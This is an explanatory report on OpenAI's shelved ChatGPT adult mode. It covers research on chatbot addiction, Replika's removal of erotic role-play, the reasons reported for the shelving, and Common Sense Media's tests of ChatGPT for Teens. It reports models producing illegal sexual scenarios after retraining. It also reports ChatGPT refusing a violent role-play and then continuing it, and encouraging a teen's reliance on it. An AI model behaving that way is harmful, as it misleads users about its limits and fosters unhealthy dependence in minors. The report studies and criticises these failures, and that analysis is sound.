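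Other research points to benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A supporter of adult mode could therefore argue that an adult with no one to text might be better off with a chatbot than with nothing. But the studies are about companionship, and it is unclear whether erotic chat would add to that benefit or undermine it.

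### Compulsive use in users' own accounts

The most detailed evidence on compulsive use comes from people who consider themselves addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. It argues that chatbots are addictive because they give people exactly what they want with almost no effort. The most common type in the sample, with 125 cases, was escapist role-play, in which users become absorbed in invented characters and worlds. Emotional attachment to a chatbot companion accounted for 86 cases.

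Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. A substantial share of all the cases involved sexual content. The researchers selected posts about addiction, so these percentages don't measure how many chatbot users become addicted. The posts do show that some people feel their use is compulsive and that sex is sometimes part of it.

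The study offers less support for the fear of drift towards extreme content. The nearest concept in addiction research is tolerance, which means needing more of something to get the same effect. Shen and colleagues include tolerance when explaining how addictions work, but do not list it among the symptoms they found. This is only weak evidence against drift, because people asking for help to stop may not mention how their sexual requests have changed.

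Their results also complicate the distinction OpenAI's rules draw between creative writing and sexual chat. In this sample, role-play with fictional characters was a larger source of trouble than pretend relationships. If that holds more widely, an adult mode restricted to fiction would not necessarily have been safer.

### When Replika removed erotic role-play

The nearest thing to a real-world test of erotic chat came in 2023, when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Roughly half its users regarded their chatbot as a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Users on Reddit wrote that they felt "sexually rejected" and that their companions had been "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

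*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the update and found more language of mourning and mental distress afterward, along with anger at the company. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, a fivefold increase but still fewer than one post in 150. The comparison can't establish that the update caused these differences, a limitation noted in the paper, and people who post on a Replika forum are probably among the app's most attached users.

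The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal from an addiction, while noting that no clinical diagnosis may apply. Grief would also explain them. Users complained of losing both sex and a partner's personality, so the episode can't separate erotic dependence from ordinary attachment. The protests looked similar when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, even though it had not removed any erotic feature.

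There is other evidence that sex may not be central to these relationships. *Me and My Bot* (2026) classified posts in Reddit's AI companion communities by their main topic and found that fewer than 8% of those about relationships with chatbots were mainly about sexual role-play. Companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. The figure does not measure how often users have sexual chats, because people may avoid discussing sex in public forums and a post about love that also mentioned sex would count as romance.

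Replika's users had become attached to their chatbots while erotic role-play was available, and the company eventually reversed its decision to remove it. For OpenAI, this meant that adult mode would be hard to launch as an experiment, because withdrawing it could hurt users who had grown attached.

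## Delay, shelving and the position since, March to December 2026

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March 2026, before it had launched, and said the feature was still coming. On 26 March the company put the plan on hold indefinitely.

### The delay in early March

OpenAI had aimed to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. On 9 March, Android Authority relayed a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson to the journalist Alex Heath, which said the company was "pushing out the launch of adult mode" to work on things that mattered to more users. The spokesperson listed gains in intelligence, improvements to ChatGPT's personality, more personalisation and a more proactive chatbot.

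OpenAI told Axios that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026).

These explanations differ slightly. If other work was simply more urgent, adult mode could have been nearly finished, but if OpenAI still had to get the experience right, the feature wasn't ready. Android Authority favoured the first explanation and wrote that the team did not appear to be running into roadblocks, though within three weeks the *Financial Times* had reported several.

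The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had delayed adult mode while debating internally whether to scrap it, according to Business Today. It is unclear whether this refers to the December delay, the March one or both. If the debate was still going on in early March, OpenAI was telling the public that adult mode would take longer while people inside the company were undecided about launching it.

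### On hold indefinitely

After the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the project, the company confirmed that it was "on hold". OpenAI told the newspaper that it would decide about the product only after long-term research into how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

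Some outlets described this as the end of the plan. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "indefinitely" abandoned it, and the German site heise online used the word "buries" in its headline. OpenAI's own wording was weaker, since it left the product decision open. The difference may be small in practice, because none of the reported statements included a timetable for the research, named who would carry it out, or described a result that would lead OpenAI to launch.

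In January, OpenAI told its advisers on the Expert Council that it would go ahead despite their warning about emotional dependence. By late March, it was giving a similar concern as its official reason for waiting. The advisers may have changed the company's mind, or OpenAI may have had several reasons to stop and cited the most respectable one.

The research would also be difficult to do well. To find out whether erotic chat makes people more dependent, researchers would have to randomly assign some adults to it and others to ordinary conversation, then follow both groups for months. They would need a model that can write erotica and stay within limits, which OpenAI reportedly did not have. OpenAI could instead survey people who already use other companies' erotic chatbots, but it couldn't then tell whether the chatbots made people more dependent or whether people prone to dependence were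 more likely to choose them.

### Who gave which reason

In March, OpenAI itself gave only two reasons: more urgent work and the need for research. Most of the others come from the *Financial Times*, which relied on anonymous sources. AFP, The Next Web, heise online, Engadget, Business Today and Android Authority all drew on that one report, so they do not independently confirm it.

| Reason | Who gave it |
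|---|---|
| Other work mattered to more users | OpenAI, in early March |
| The effects of explicit chats and attachment needed long-term research | OpenAI, on 26 March |
| Models were hard to retrain without also producing illegal scenarios | The *Financial Times* |
| Investors saw little gain for the risk to OpenAI's reputation | Two people familiar with the matter, speaking to the *Financial Times* |
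| Staff doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission | The *Financial Times* |
| The age check made too many errors | The *Financial Times*; OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards |
| OpenAI was cutting side projects | Executives, who spoke of peripheral projects in general; reporters applied this to adult mode |

### The difficulty of training for erotica

OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid explicit sexual content. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's engineers found it harder than expected to reverse part of that training for adult mode without weakening the rest. When they used datasets that included sexual content, the models also wrote about illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which the engineers struggled to filter out.

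heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* places the problem one step earlier, in the training material, from which OpenAI could not reliably remove illegal content. The two accounts fit together. A model trained on stories that include a theme is likely to reproduce it, so whatever the engineers failed to remove from the data could turn up later in the model's replies. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had trouble getting rid of such references in testing.

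Filtering would be difficult. A story can establish in its opening line that two characters are brother and sister and never mention it again, so a filter that checks one passage at a time would miss it. A stricter filter might block a novel about someone recovering from abuse. The model also has to apply the rule over a long conversation in which the user adds details gradually, and each message may look acceptable on its own.

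"Illegal scenarios" probably means acts that would be crimes in real life, since a written story about a crime is not necessarily a crime. A single sentence in the Model Spec forbids both erotica and depictions of illegal sexual activities. Adult mode would have lifted the ban on erotica for adults and kept the ban on illegal sexual activities. If a model treats both as the same kind of forbidden material, training it to allow erotica may make it more permissive about both.

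OpenAI's own tests had shown something similar in December, when GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than the company wanted. Getting a model to write about sex on request while always staying within fixed limits was therefore probably harder than getting it to write about sex at all.

Neither of the two themes in these reports necessarily involves minors, the one sexual subject that OpenAI's rules never allow. Still, a model that produces one forbidden theme may produce another, and with around a billion users even a very rare failure would happen often. Smaller companies already sell erotic chatbots, but The Next Web described those companies as "less scrutinised", and OpenAI could not expect the same tolerance.

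Better data or filters could remove this obstacle, and OpenAI's models have changed a great deal since March. Removing it would not resolve the objections about attachment.

### Investors and the money

Some investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web. Critics had suspected in October 2025 that the plan was entirely about money, but if these investors were right, it would have made too little to justify the risk.

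Both views may have been reasonable at the time. Axios noted that Altman announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and erotica might have brought some of them back. By March, investors were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants and sell to businesses. Business customers pay for the work the software does, so using erotica to get people to spend more time on ChatGPT would not increase those sales. Some employers might also hesitate to buy from a company known for erotic chat.

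The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been the decisive one. heise online said investor criticism and internal resistance were both reportedly decisive. Neither outlet offers evidence of which reasons mattered more, and the *Financial Times*'s sources may have known only the part of the discussion they were involved in.

### Objections from staff

AFP reported that some employees questioned whether adult mode was compatible with OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that its technology benefits humanity. Launching it later, when engineers had time to spare, could satisfy employees who thought erotica was too trivial to spend effort on, but not any who thought it was harmful.

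The only quoted remark is an objection of the second kind. Heise online, citing the newspaper, quoted a person who had reportedly left OpenAI because of the plan as saying, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family." Android Authority likewise attributed the internal resistance to concerns about unhealthy attachment and minors' exposure to sexual content. These reports don't show how many employees objected, or whether others wanted the feature to go ahead.

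### Sora and the other retreats

OpenAI shut down its Sora video app in the same week. Disney then withdrew from a three-year licensing deal that would have let Sora users make videos with Disney characters. It also abandoned a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI, none of which it had paid. AFP linked the shelving of adult mode to an effort to cut what executives called peripheral projects. Axios saw it as part of a shift away from risky consumer features and towards business tools, as competition from Anthropic grew.

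Adult mode is only partly comparable to Sora, which generated video and, The Next Web reported, used vast amounts of computing power relative to its revenue. Adult mode would have been text only, so it would probably have cost little more to run than ordinary chats. Shelving it saved engineers' and managers' time and spared OpenAI a controversy. OpenAI said it would move resources to robotics and autonomous software agents, but shelving a small text feature cannot have freed up much for either.

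Lawsuits may have mattered too. The Next Web thought that pressure from lawsuits, investors and internal dissent was beginning to hold OpenAI back. That week, OpenAI listed the suits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business in a financial document for investors. The Next Web counted at least eight such suits at the time, including the Raine case. If OpenAI had launched adult mode after its advisers' warning and a user had then come to harm, the user's family could have argued in court that the company knew of the danger.

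The Next Web argued that OpenAI habitually announces products before solving their problems, then presents its retreat as prudence. The dates for adult mode support the first part of that criticism. When Altman promised erotica by December 2025, OpenAI had not yet rolled out age prediction, and its models could not yet write erotica within the rules. The promise of research may have been only a dignified way to back out, depending on whether OpenAI does any.

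### The position in December 2026

ChatGPT still has no adult mode, and OpenAI has announced no new date. The company's last known statements about the plan are from 26 March. Altman does not appear to have discussed it publicly since then, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the research it promised.

One of the most recent accounts is *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* ("ChatGPT considers allowing option for adult content"), a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica from 6 September 2026. It describes adult mode as postponed without a date but not cancelled, and notes that ChatGPT still restricts requests for erotic content. The headline makes the plan sound more active than the column does. The column quotes nobody from OpenAI, so it is not evidence that the company had resumed work.

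OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT from 21 September to 30 October 2026 list dozens of changes, but no adult mode. Two new features are limited to users aged 18 and older, but one is an agent that works on tasks between conversations and the other suggests the user's next message in a coding tool. Another feature, "locked chats", hides selected conversations behind a PIN but doesn't change what ChatGPT will write.

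The rules for adults are therefore roughly the same as when Altman made his announcement. ChatGPT can discuss sexual health, relationships and sex education, and it can write love scenes without explicit detail. The ban on erotica still stands, as far as OpenAI's notes on later revisions of the Model Spec show. A user who asks ChatGPT to play a lover and talk dirty can still expect a refusal once the request becomes explicit.

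### "Reduce sensitive content"

ChatGPT has a setting that limits sensitive material, the opposite of "Naughty chats". When "Reduce sensitive content" is on, ChatGPT may respond more cautiously to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*. OpenAI warns that the setting makes such content less likely but does not rule it out.

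| | "Naughty chats" | "Reduce sensitive content" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when on | "spicier, adult-themed language" on request | More caution about sex, violence and other sensitive topics |
| Who it is for | Adults only | Teenagers, and adults who want it |
| Default | Not stated in the app's text | On for teenagers; off once an account leaves the teen version |
| Status | Never launched | In use |

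Adults can find the setting under "Safety". Turning it off gives them only the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT. If a 30-year-old asks ChatGPT to act out a first date, it can normally do so with the setting off but may hold back with it on. If they ask for an explicit sex scene with the chatbot, the ban on erotica applies either way.

Teenagers cannot turn the setting off themselves. A parent with a linked account may be able to do it for them, but OpenAI says its other protections for teenagers still apply. The change may affect only new conversations, so an existing chat can continue under the old setting for a while.

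### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has continued to work on separating adult users from minors without the erotica feature that made the work urgent. On 18 August 2026 it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens to all users who give their age as 13 to 17 or who its software predicts are under 18. Constantin reported that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said teenagers would not need a new account or have to change anything.

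The version for teenagers uses the same app and model as the adult version, although its name suggests a separate product. It consists of settings, instructions to the model, classifiers (software that sorts messages or accounts into categories) and interface features that OpenAI turns on for particular accounts. Some of these are about homework, while others limit the relationship a teenager can have with the chatbot. Jonas said the model should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has personal feelings. OpenAI's rules also bar first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic.

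These limits go beyond sex to address the kind of attachment the Expert Council had warned about, but they apply only to teenagers. Adults can still have a chatbot that acts "like a friend", as Altman promised in October 2025.

### What Common Sense Media tested

Common Sense Media ran the most thorough outside test of ChatGPT for Teens. It had also tested ChatGPT with teen accounts shortly before the launch, so it could compare the two versions. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts with registered ages from 13 to 17. They also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to check whether the software would detect a child using an adult's birth date.

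The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it to teenagers, but sexual content was not the reason. In tests on accounts that OpenAI knew belonged to teenagers, ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, stated the limit and changed the subject. It had also done so before the launch, so the refusals can't be attributed to the new version.

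The model was less consistent when romance was only implied. It declined when told "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" or whether it had seen any hot guys at the gym, ChatGPT answered as a partner would. A filter for romantic statements can miss a question that assumes a romance. These replies were not sexual, but they were the kind of role-play that OpenAI's rules for teenagers are supposed to prevent.

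ChatGPT showed another weakness in violent role-play. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it wrote that it would not, then continued the scene in the next sentence. Common Sense Media did not find this with sexual role-play, but the example shows that ChatGPT can correctly refuse at the start of a reply and still produce the content it refused. This would have mattered a good deal in an adult mode with limits on illegal themes.

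ChatGPT also continued to behave like a friend. The testers put 168 prompts about feelings, friendship and growing up to a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch, and most answers were practically the same. When a tester confessed to a crush, ChatGPT said it could not be a romantic partner but offered to "keep chatting in a friendly way". When a tester mentioned friends who thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI had promised more frequent reminders to take a break. The testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

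The poor rating came mainly from conversations about mental health. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after it. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. These figures suggest that ChatGPT's handling of crises, half of the worry about a "sexy suicide coach", was still a problem for teenagers six months after the shelving. The tests don't show how ChatGPT treats adults in the same situation.

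### Whether the age separation worked

The accounts registered to 19-year-olds are the best test of the age gate, and OpenAI never moved them to the teen version. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They said they were 13 and wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework.

ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, and it adapted to that age, but the account kept its adult settings. This suggests that information from a chat does not by itself change an account's status. Common Sense Media pointed out that parents who see such a reply could easily conclude that the teen protections are on.

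One sentence may not justify switching an account to the teen version, because a user who writes "I'm 13" may be joking, quoting a character or asking on behalf of a child. But a week of messages about school timetables and homework is much stronger evidence, and OpenAI has promised to choose the teen version when it is unsure.

The results show that the ban on sexual role-play holds up well once an account is in the teen version, but that getting teenagers into that version is much less reliable if they lie about their age at sign-up. The group doesn't list sexual role-play among the topics for the adult accounts, so the test doesn't show what ChatGPT would have written if one of these supposed 13-year-olds had asked for it. If adult mode had been available with no further age check, all of the accounts would have qualified for it.

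Common Sense Media recommended that OpenAI treat every user as a minor until it has verified that they are an adult. That would close the gap, but OpenAI would have to ask most of ChatGPT's adult users for a selfie or an ID.

OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts and received no parent alerts. OpenAI responded that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer, so the objection explains only part of the result, and it does not apply to the 19-year-olds' accounts.

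The group acknowledges limits to its assessment. Any change to the underlying model between July and September could account for differences that look like effects of the teen version. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice mode or image generation. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, also discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from the makers of some of the products it evaluates. It says it keeps full editorial control.

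### Inquiries and laws

When OpenAI shelved adult mode, the US Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into how chatbots could harm children and teenagers. AFP reported that OpenAI was one of several companies involved. The inquiry is broader than sexual content, and such an inquiry is not an accusation. But launching erotica during the inquiry would have invited questions about the age gate's error rate, which OpenAI had not published.

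State laws could have affected the design more directly. Several US states had passed or proposed laws that require platforms to verify users' ages before showing them adult material, according to The Next Web. If such a law covered erotic text from a chatbot, OpenAI might have had to ask every adult who wanted the feature for proof of age, instead of estimating age from their habits. The company could have done this only in those states, as it already does with age checks in countries that require them, or everywhere, so that all users of the feature would have been "verified adults".

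California has also passed a law on teenagers' data. According to Common Sense Media, it will require companies to turn off settings such as personalised advertising for teenagers in the state, who should not be able to turn them back on by themselves. The law doesn't concern erotica, but companies can apply it only to users they recognise as teenagers. A 15-year-old whose account gives an adult's birth date would probably miss that protection too.
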